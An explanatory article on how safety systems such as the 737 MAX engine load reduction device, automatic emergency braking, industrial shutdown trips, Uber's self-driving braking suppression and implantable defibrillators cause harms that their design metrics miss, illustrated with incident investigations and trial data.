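# Harms caused by deployed safety systems and missed by their design metrics

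## What safety systems do and how they are measured

A safety system is equipment, software or a fixed procedure that acts, or makes a person act, to prevent or reduce harm. Examples include automatic emergency brakes in cars, flight protections that lower an airliner's nose when sensor readings indicate a stall, alarms on hospital monitors, routines that stop a driverless taxi, and scanners that screen for weapons at a school entrance. Engineers and regulators judge each system mostly by how well it prevents the one harm it was built to prevent, using measures such as crashes avoided, stalls averted or weapons found. Many of them do that job well. The same systems can also injure people, block their way, delay help or lead to false accusations, and the usual performance measures leave out most of those harms.

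In 2023, an engine part on the Boeing 737 MAX filled two aircraft with smoke while working as designed.

### The load reduction device

The 737 MAX has two LEAP-1B engines made by CFM International. If a large bird breaks a fan blade, the fast-turning fan at the front of the engine becomes unbalanced, and the shaking can damage the engine, the wing and the surrounding structure. The load reduction device is a mechanical fuse meant to limit this damage. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, explains in *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025) that the device gives way at a set load. The fan then comes loose from its supports and passes less vibration to the airframe. Pilots do not activate or control the device.

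When the device gives way, it also lets oil from the sump and its supply tubes leak into the air flowing through the engine's core. The leak is upstream of the ports that supply "bleed air", the compressed air that ventilates the cockpit and cabin. The engine's heat turns the oil to smoke, which the ventilation system carries to the people on board. On the 737 MAX, the cockpit's air comes mainly from the left engine and the cabin's from both, so smoke from a strike on the left engine can prevent the pilots from seeing, while smoke from a strike on the right reaches only the passengers.

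One valve can close this path. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the valve shuts automatically when the engine's core speed drops below 62 percent, and it also shuts when the crew cuts off the engine or pulls the engine fire switch. EASA warns that if a damaged engine keeps turning above that speed, it is not isolated until the pilots act.

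The first event was on March 5, 2023, when a Southwest Airlines 737 leaving Havana struck a turkey vulture that weighed 1.8 kilograms, according to FlightGlobal. The device in the right engine activated, and thick smoke filled the cabin. The crew returned and evacuated the aircraft, and one passenger suffered a minor injury.

On December 20 of the same year, a 2.3-kilogram bald eagle went into the left engine of another Southwest 737 as it climbed out of New Orleans with 139 people on board. The flight recorder shows the left fan slowing within about two seconds, vibration rising, and the oil tank starting to empty from 16.25 quarts. About 15 seconds after the strike, the core had slowed below 62 percent, which would have closed the valve. When the fan had slowed to 6 percent, the tank held 3.5 quarts, a loss of roughly 12 litres. Most of that oil never reached the ventilation system, but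 NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026) reports that the pilots later estimated smoke filled the cockpit within 5 seconds of appearing. The first officer could not clearly see the captain, who could barely read his instruments and thought he might have to fly on the head-up display alone. The smoke began to clear once the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, and they landed with no injuries. The day was clear, and the captain told investigators that at night or in cloud it would have been "extremely challenging".

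CFM said of the two events that load reduction devices had been in wide use for more than 20 years and had "operated as designed", FlightGlobal reported. That appears to be true, but a device can operate as designed and still cause harm. Nobody has published an estimate of what the unbalanced fans would have done to either aircraft without the device, so its benefit on these two flights remains unknown, though the engineering reason for it is not in dispute.

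### Recommendations and the software fix

Boeing's safety review board decided that the Havana event was not a safety concern, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*. In January 2024 the company told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the New Orleans event did not meet its criteria for a safety issue either, but reversed itself three days later. In February it issued a bulletin to flight crews. Crews facing engine trouble and smoke together have two checklists to choose from. Among other advice, Boeing told them to run the one for engine fire or severe damage first because it isolates the engine.

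In October 2024, FAA accident investigators urged the agency to make 737 MAX crews take off with at least the left engine's bleed air switched off. They wanted quick action because visibility in the cockpit could fall to five inches within 30 seconds of a left-engine activation. The FAA's Corrective Action Review Board refused in November, arguing that a changed take-off procedure could add to pilots' workload and create new hazards. This argument was reasonable, since take-off is a bad time for extra steps, the change would affect every flight, and only two activations had ever produced smoke. But the refusal left crews depending on their knowledge of a bulletin until a permanent fix arrived.

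The NTSB found that knowledge patchy. Some 737 pilots it spoke to did not fully know about the two incidents, as Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* relates. In June 2025 the board issued five recommendations, which it lists in NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines*:

- The FAA should ensure that airlines tell their crews about the smoke and what to do about it. The board marked this one urgent.
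- Boeing should complete and certify a software change that prevents or limits the smoke.
- CFM should do the same from the engine side.
- The FAA and EASA should then require every operator of LEAP-1B aircraft to install it.
- The FAA, EASA and China's regulator should find out whether the related LEAP-1A and LEAP-1C engines, on some Airbus and Comac jets, carry the same risk.

With the change, software in the engine's electronic control will close the bleed air valve as soon as it detects that the device has activated, without waiting for the core to slow down.

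The software has been slow to arrive. In June 2025, Aviation Week expected it in the first quarter of 2026. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general estimated in an April 2026 audit that the software would be finished sometime in 2026 and installed across the fleet by mid-2028, The Spokesman-Review reported. The FAA plans to make the change mandatory (Broderick, *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix*). US carriers were flying 612 of the affected Boeings in May 2025. Nobody had reported another activation up to January 2026, so the risk to any one flight is small. Until the software is installed, that risk depends mostly on how quickly the crew reacts.

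*FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events in Boeing 737*, an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, reaches the conclusion in its title but also calls for further assessment. The auditors concluded that the review board had not dealt with every concern its own investigators raised and that training simulators did not adequately reproduce the device or the smoke.

### Working parts and inadequate specifications

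A safety intervention is an action, such as disconnecting the fan, that a system takes or forces on a person to prevent or reduce harm. The design metric is the quantity that engineers design, test or approve the system against. For the load reduction device, this is roughly the load that a broken fan passes to the engine and the airframe.

Any detector can make two kinds of error. A false activation is an intervention when the hazard is absent, such as a smoke alarm set off by toast. A missed activation is a failure to intervene in time to help when the hazard is present. Neither error occurred on the Havana and New Orleans flights, since both fans were out of balance and both devices gave way. A tally of correct and incorrect activations would therefore count both flights as successes.

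They exhibit a functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises when the specification or the system's capability falls short, even though every part works as specified. The device and the shutoff valve both met their specifications, but the valve's specification tied automatic closure to core speed rather than to the event that lets the oil in. The gap lay between the two specifications, so inspecting either part for defects would not have revealed it.

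The car industry has separate standards for the two problems. ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor cable, a flipped memory cell, or a programming error that makes the software depart from its specification. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and grade each on how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause injury, and how well a driver could control the outcome. Together, the grades determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require more rigorous design and testing. Hazards in a class below A need only ordinary quality control.

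ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system has malfunctioned, which ISO 26262 does not. For example, a car's radar may be working correctly when it returns a strong echo from a steel bridge ahead, and the braking software may treat the bridge as a stopped lorry. Under the standard, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and for foreseeable misuse by drivers. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the system operates. They can only search for unknown hazards, and the evidence they gather can show only that few remain.

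Neither standard applies to aircraft engines, which have their own certification rules, but the distinction is still relevant. It also affects which remedies work. A broken part calls for repair, redundancy or a better supplier, but adding a second load reduction device of the same design, or making the existing one more reliable, would have done nothing about the smoke.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

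Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a method of hazard analysis around cases of this sort. She set it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and, with John Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The name stands for system-theoretic process analysis. Older methods mostly ask which component might fail and trace the consequences. STPA treats safety as a problem of control: a controller, human or automatic, issues commands to a process, and an accident can follow from a command that was wrong for the circumstances even if every component obeyed it. Leveson's term for such a command is an unsafe control action, and there are four ways for one to arise. With an automatic brake as the controller:

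- The command is absent when it is needed. A pedestrian steps into the road and the car does not brake.
- The command is present in a situation where it creates a hazard. The car brakes hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The car starts to brake when the pedestrian is already a metre from the bumper.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The car halts on a slope, releases the brake before the driver has taken over, and rolls.

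Counts of false and missed activations don't capture every way a safety system's commands can cause harm. A missed activation is a command that is absent or late, and a false activation is a command given when there is no hazard. But a command can also do harm when the hazard is real, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over after a collision in 2023 with a pedestrian underneath it. These counts also tend to leave out commands that last too long or end too soon, since the system activated for good reason.

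On the 737 MAX, the list applies to the valve, since the fuse takes no commands. In New Orleans, the automatic command to close the valve was due about 15 seconds after the bird strike, by which time the pilots may already have been unable to see. In an engine that kept running fast, there would have been no automatic command. The new software addresses both cases by changing what triggers the command. It will also be a safety intervention that could activate falsely, and closing the valve needlessly would cut off one engine's contribution to the air supply.

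### Why engineers measure one hazard at a time

Narrow design metrics are still useful because they can be tested and enforced. US certification rules require an engine maker to release a critical fan blade on a running engine and show that, for at least 15 seconds or until the damage shuts the engine down, it contains the damage, does not catch fire and stays on its mounts. The test has a clear pass or fail result, two laboratories can repeat it, a regulator can refuse a certificate based on it, and a manufacturer knows in advance what it has to achieve. A requirement to do no harm overall would have none of these properties. Nobody could say when testing was finished, and a regulator who tried to enforce it would end up arguing about which harms to include.

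Certification also covered toxic air. A separate US rule on engine safety analysis classifies toxic bleed air that could incapacitate people as a hazardous effect, and the manufacturer must show that such effects are "extremely remote", meaning at most about one in ten million engine flight hours. But the analysis can cover only the sequences of events that engineers anticipate, and a blade-off test takes place on a stand, with no cockpit connected to the bleed air duct.

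Tests can therefore miss harm caused by the safety system itself. The vibration test, for example, does not measure smoke. The reporting rules also left out this kind of harm. Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately of an in-flight fire, or of an internal engine failure that throws debris out other than through the exhaust. The New Orleans event involved oil and smoke but no fire or escaping debris, so Southwest did not have to report it. The NTSB opened its investigation only after the FAA told it about the event in November 2024, eleven months after it happened.

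A metric also does not cover people who are not part of the test. A typical track test of automatic braking uses one car and one target, and measures whether the car hits the target or how fast it is going when it does. If no vehicle follows the car, the test cannot show what hard braking does to a driver behind it. That driver did not buy the system and may not know that it exists.

The third omission is how people respond. According to the NTSB's 2026 report on smoke training, US rules require that an airliner be able to clear smoke from the cockpit within 90 seconds of the crew starting the emergency procedure. This is a sensible test of ducts and valves, but it excludes the time the crew takes to start, and a crew that cannot find the switches may take much of another 90 seconds. The rules also did not require pilots to practise in simulated smoke. Instructors could choose whether to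 include the scenario, and those who did simply announced that the cockpit was filling with smoke. The New Orleans captain, himself a check pilot, said his training had not prepared him for the surprise and the adrenaline.

Users' behaviour can change over months as well as seconds. A driver with a blind-spot warning light may stop looking over his shoulder, and a nurse who hears a hundred needless alarms in a shift may be slow to answer the next. Tests run without the equipment's eventual users, or with users new to it, cannot detect these changes.

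## Interventions when there is no hazard

When a hazard is rare, a detector has far more chances to give a false alarm than a true one, so even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it activates. A hospital monitor that gives a hundred needless alarms in a shift may therefore still be a good detector.

### Base rates and positive predictive value

The base rate is how often the hazard occurs among all the situations a system monitors. The positive predictive value is the share of activations in which the hazard was really present. Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real hazards that the system detects, and *f* for the share of harmless situations in which it activates anyway. Then:

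positive predictive value = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The numerator counts correct activations and the denominator counts all activations. If *p* is very small, harmless situations are so common that even a tiny *f* can make most activations false.

A hypothetical car meets one real emergency per 100,000 miles. Its automatic brake detects 90 percent of emergencies, so over that distance it activates correctly 0.9 times on average. It also brakes twice when there is no hazard. Its positive predictive value is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 2), or about 31 percent. At an average of 30 mph, the car takes about 12 million seconds to travel 100,000 miles. If the software makes one decision per second, more than two-thirds of its activations are mistakes even though it brakes wrongly in only about one decision in six million.

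If the brake caught every emergency, the share of activations that are right would rise only to 33 percent, whereas halving the false activations would raise it to 47 percent. The share is also lower where emergencies are rarer, even with the same equipment. For a driver who meets one emergency in a million miles, only about 4 percent of activations would be right. On a test track, where nearly every run contains a target, almost all of them would be. The same arithmetic applies to gun detectors in schools, since hardly anyone who walks past one is carrying a gun.

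A system with a low positive predictive value can still do more good than harm. Braking makes sense when the probability of a collision, multiplied by the harm that braking would avert, exceeds the probability of no collision multiplied by the harm of braking needlessly. Suppose one needless activation in 500 leads to a crash. The invented car would then cause 0.004 crashes per 100,000 miles and prevent up to 0.9, which is a net benefit. But some of the people in the crashes it caused would be in other cars, and the result depends on the one-in-500 figure, which is also invented.

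### From sensor to brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually uses radar, a camera or both. The radar measures the distance to an object from the delay of its echo, and the closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. The camera helps distinguish a car from a pedestrian or a road sign. Software combines these readings, tracks each object and predicts whether it will be in the car's path. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. If that time gets too short, the car warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. Drivers can usually override the braking by pressing the accelerator or steering sharply.

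Emergency braking software may mistake a steel plate in the road for an obstacle, although a car can drive over it. On a bend, a parked car or a guardrail may be straight ahead of the bumper without being in the car's path. Truck drivers have told US regulators about false activations set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on curves, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. The software can wait for more measurements before deciding, but a car at 62 mph travels 28 metres every second. Uber's developers went further and held back emergency braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

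Braking when there is no hazard is most dangerous to the vehicle behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 65 mph, one second (29 metres) apart. The first brakes hard to a stop. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car travels about 44 metres before braking, 15 more than the gap, so it hits the first. A loaded lorry, which cannot brake as hard, would need a longer gap.

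A brief slowdown is much less dangerous. If the first car loses 20 mph over two seconds and its driver then presses the accelerator, the gap to the second car shrinks by about 11 metres, assuming the same reaction time and firm braking by the second driver. Whether a false activation causes a crash therefore depends on how hard and how long the car brakes, and on how closely the next vehicle follows.

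### The Honda and Tesla investigations

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated unexpected braking in Honda and Tesla vehicles. It opened the first Honda case in February 2022, covering about 1.73 million CR-V and Accord cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints and six alleged crashes at that point. In 2024 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and widened it to almost 3 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*.

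By then NHTSA had 1,294 complaints from drivers, 31 of which alleged a crash and 50 an injury. After Honda's reports were added and duplicates removed, the total was 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate to the alleged defect". Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits. Many of those customers said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had told them the brakes normally worked that way.

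A second Honda investigation covers 295,125 Insights and Passports. According to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it reached the engineering analysis stage in January 2025, with 475 reports of inadvertent braking after duplicates were removed. Three of the reports alleged a crash. The document's text gives two reports of injury, but its table lists three.

NHTSA does not appear to have closed either Honda case, but in July 2026 the company told its dealers to update the braking software on 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) says that "unexpected vehicle deceleration may occur" because of "software programming issues". The company called this a product update, not a recall, and it does not cover the newer cars in NHTSA's first case. "Software programming issues" could mean that the software departed from its specification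 or that it followed an inadequate one.

The update covers the same models and years as a class action that Honda won before a federal jury in California in 2026. CarComplaints' *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial* reported Honda's argument that a braking system can be imperfect without being legally defective, and that its manuals warn of the limitations. The verdict settled Honda's liability to those owners but does not show how often the brakes activate when there is no hazard.

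NHTSA opened its investigation of unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in February 2022, a few months after complaints began to rise, and closed it on June 29, 2026 without requiring any action. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives a final count of 1,182 complaints for 695,000 cars. Tesla had 25,731 reports of its own, some of them duplicates. None of the reports involved a crash or an injury.

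The braking in these reports came from Tesla's cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving functions, which NHTSA treats as distinct from AEB. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface, and most pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link to its mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that the closure did not mean there was no defect.

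Per car, Tesla owners filed about four times as many complaints with NHTSA as Honda owners did in the CR-V and Accord case, but only the Honda complaints alleged crashes. The most likely explanation is that emergency braking is harder and lasts longer than a lapse in cruise control, though NHTSA has not tested this. Complaints are also a poor measure of frequency, since NHTSA noticed that Tesla complaints rose around recalls and news coverage. The published counts omit the miles driven and the number of correct activations, so they cannot give a positive predictive value for either company's brakes.

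Heavy trucks also have problems with automatic braking when there is no hazard. Land Line reported that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane.

### The US braking standard

Nearly all new US cars already have automatic emergency braking. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, sets out how well it must work. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also respond to an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The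 agency put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, according to a Reuters report that Boursorama published in French translation, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

The standard has two tests for false activations, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. When the driver is not braking, the car fails if its automatic braking reaches 0.25 g, so it can lose about 5 mph every second and still pass.

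Neither of NHTSA's two false-activation tests includes an overpass, a guardrail on a bend or a shadow, although drivers blame all three for false braking. The tests are also too short to measure a rare event, since each run covers only a few hundred metres. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car brakes falsely less than twice per 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would have to drive it 150,000 miles without a false activation. When NHTSA proposed the tests, it acknowledged that they set only a minimum and could not eliminate false activations.

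Manufacturers object mainly to the requirement to avoid contact at up to 62 mph. Their lobby group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called it "practically impossible" with available technology. According to Boursorama, the group's president, John Bozzella, predicted that without substantial changes, cars would become unpredictable and erratic to drive and manufacturers might stop selling some models.

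The physics of stopping gives the objection some support. Braking at 0.9 g, close to the limit on dry tarmac, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 44 metres from 62 mph. To avoid a stationary car, it must start braking 0.6 seconds before impact at 25 mph and 1.6 seconds before at 62 mph. Swerving takes about the same time at any speed, roughly 0.8 seconds to move 1.8 metres sideways at 0.6 g. The system can therefore wait until it is too late to swerve at 25 mph, but at 62 mph it must brake while the driver could still be about to change lanes. It will sometimes brake for a collision that would not have happened. European rules avoid part of this problem by allowing a slower impact at higher speeds instead of requiring the system to prevent one.

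NHTSA answered in 2024 that at least one car it had tested could already meet the requirements for braking for vehicles ahead, and that manufacturers had until September 2029 to bring the others up to that level. That car's success shows that the braking is possible, but not how often the car would brake in ordinary traffic when there was no hazard, which was the other half of the objection. The agency granted parts of the manufacturers' petitions in November 2024 but left the standard largely unchanged. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the following month the court suspended the case at the government's request while the new administration reviewed the standard.

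On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline to September 2031 for most manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. In the agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB had performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, and safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add procedures for checking whether a car detects a fault in its AEB and alerts the driver, as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes. The 2029 deadline stays in force unless NHTSA makes the change final.

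The test results cover missed or late activations, so they support the manufacturers' position on feasibility but do not test their prediction of erratic braking. NHTSA has asked for evidence on this, and might reconsider its requirements if unexpected braking proves to be a significant risk, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

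Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have long faced the same choice between missed and false activations. In a typical shutdown system, a sensor measures the pressure in a vessel, and a controller closes a valve to stop the process if the reading is too high. Engineers call this a trip, or a spurious trip if there is no hazard.

A sensor can fail by getting stuck at a normal reading, and nobody may notice until the next inspection or emergency. It can also wrongly read high and trip the plant. Adding sensors changes both risks, and the effect depends on how many of them must agree to cause a trip.

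With one sensor, the chance of failure on demand (the system failing when the plant needs it) is about *λT*/2, where *λ* is the rate of hidden failures and *T* is the time between inspections. We divide by two because a failure at a random moment goes undetected for half the interval on average. The rate of spurious trips is *σ*, the rate at which the sensor wrongly reads high.

With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, both must be stuck for the system to fail. The probability that both are stuck averages (*λT*)²/3 over the interval. But either sensor can also cause a spurious trip, so the rate of spurious trips doubles.

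With three sensors, two of which must agree, the system fails if any two are stuck. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of failure is (*λT*)², three times as high as in the either-of-two arrangement. A spurious trip happens only if a second sensor reads high before anyone repairs the first. If a repair takes time *R*, the rate of spurious trips is about 6*σ*²*R*.

Suppose each sensor has one hidden failure in 50 years and one false high reading in 20 years, engineers inspect it once a year, and a repair takes three days. The standard approximations then give:

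| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | one in 20 years |
| Either of two | 1 in 7,500 | one in 10 years |
| Two of three | 1 in 2,500 | one in about 8,100 years |

Either-of-two voting catches the most real emergencies but also causes the most spurious trips. Two-of-three voting requires a third sensor and gives up some of that protection, but it almost eliminates spurious trips.

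An estimate of 8,100 years between spurious trips is too high for any real plant, because the approximations treat the sensors as independent and leave out common causes, single events that make several sensors fail together. The same technician may calibrate all three wrongly, or one cold night may freeze all their pressure lines. If 5 percent of failures had a common cause, the two-of-three system would fail about once in 1,100 demands and trip spuriously about once in 380 years. That is still much better than a single sensor, but common causes would produce most of the spurious trips and more than half of the failures on demand. Similarly, requiring a car's radar and camera to agree will not prevent a false activation if both see a real object and the software wrongly places it in the car's path.

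A spurious trip shuts down a plant when there is no hazard, and both the shutdown and the restart that follows carry risks. Temperatures and pressures change quickly, flows stop or reverse, and operators manually control equipment that usually runs automatically. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while workers were restarting a unit after maintenance.

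Stopping one machine can also endanger people who depend on it. On August 9, 2019, the frequency of Britain's electricity supply briefly dropped after a lightning strike and the loss of two large generators. Protective software shut down dozens of commuter trains around London, although the dip had not damaged them. Drivers could restart some, but others had to wait for a technician, and passengers were stuck on board for hours.

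## Interventions delayed or suppressed to avoid false alarms

Engineers can reduce false activations by making a system wait before it acts. During the wait, the software can check its readings, a person can take over, or the hazard can pass. If a real hazard persists, the intervention comes later than it could have. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard. But in a 2012 trial of implanted heart defibrillators, patients whose devices were slower to act received far fewer needless treatments and were less likely to die.

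### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV was approaching at about 44 mph. An automated driving system that Uber was developing controlled the car, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

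The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
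| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also had not been programmed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians who did.

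At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but no sound or light alerted her when the delay began.

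When the one-second delay ended, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the system would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the suppression because false alarms would have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. That concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count does not show how many of those 25 followed needless braking. Comfort may also have played a part. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites the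 journalist Timothy Lee's explanation that more cautious software gives a safer but less comfortable ride, with more needless braking.

The crash, like the smoke on the 737 MAX, resulted from a functional insufficiency. The NTSB found in its preliminary report that the self-driving system had been "operating normally" with no faults, according to Connecticut Public (2018).

### What the suppression cost

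When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. By simple arithmetic, full braking at that moment would have cut the impact speed to roughly 10 mph, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take full effect. But if Uber had removed only the one-second wait, the braking would have built up so slowly that the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up therefore mattered more than the wait, and the failure to predict her path mattered more than either because it used up more than four seconds.

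Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while it was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, tested a car of the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

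With the Volvo system off, the operator was the only remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. People who supervise reliable automation tend to stop watching it closely. An alert at the start of the one-second suppression would probably not have been enough, because a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react cannot take over in that time unless they have already seen the hazard.

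After the crash, Uber phased out the suppression and let braking build up four times as fast. The new software also braked to reduce the severity of unavoidable collisions and kept an object's history when its classification changed. Uber and Volvo found a way to leave the factory braking on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 mph.

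### The MADIT-RIT defibrillator trial

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms that start in its lower chambers, the ventricles. In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood, and the patient usually dies within minutes without a shock. Ventricular tachycardia is fast but more regular. It can turn into fibrillation, continue while the patient stays conscious, or stop by itself. An ICD can respond with a shock or antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of small electrical pulses that may interrupt the rhythm.

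An implantable defibrillator is triggered mainly by how fast the heart is beating and for how long. Atrial fibrillation and other rhythms that start above the ventricles can also make the heart race, but they are rarely an immediate threat to life. Treating one of them is a false activation, called inappropriate therapy. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* explains that inappropriate shocks are painful, can make patients anxious and can themselves set off a dangerous rhythm. According to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, rhythms from above the ventricles caused more than 80 percent of inappropriate shocks in the MADIT II trial, and inappropriate shocks were associated with a doubled risk of death. This does not prove that the shocks caused any deaths, because sicker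 hearts may produce both.

Doctors nevertheless set ICDs to act quickly and at fairly low heart rates. They accepted more inappropriate shocks because they believed that slower treatment would lead to sudden deaths, *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that belief in MADIT-RIT, which they published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients, all at risk of dangerous ventricular rhythms but with no history of them, to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years:

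| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Received inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Received appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

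Compared with conventional settings, the high-rate settings cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79 percent and the risk of death by 55 percent. The delayed settings reduced inappropriate treatment almost as much, but their 44 percent reduction in deaths narrowly missed statistical significance.

The reason fewer patients died is unclear. Most of the inappropriate treatments were pacing, which doctors had regarded as fairly harmless. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) raises the possibility that pacing also does harm, and calls the results "hypothesis generating". That caution seems right, since the conventional and high-rate groups differed by 18 deaths. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial.

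### Later studies and guidance

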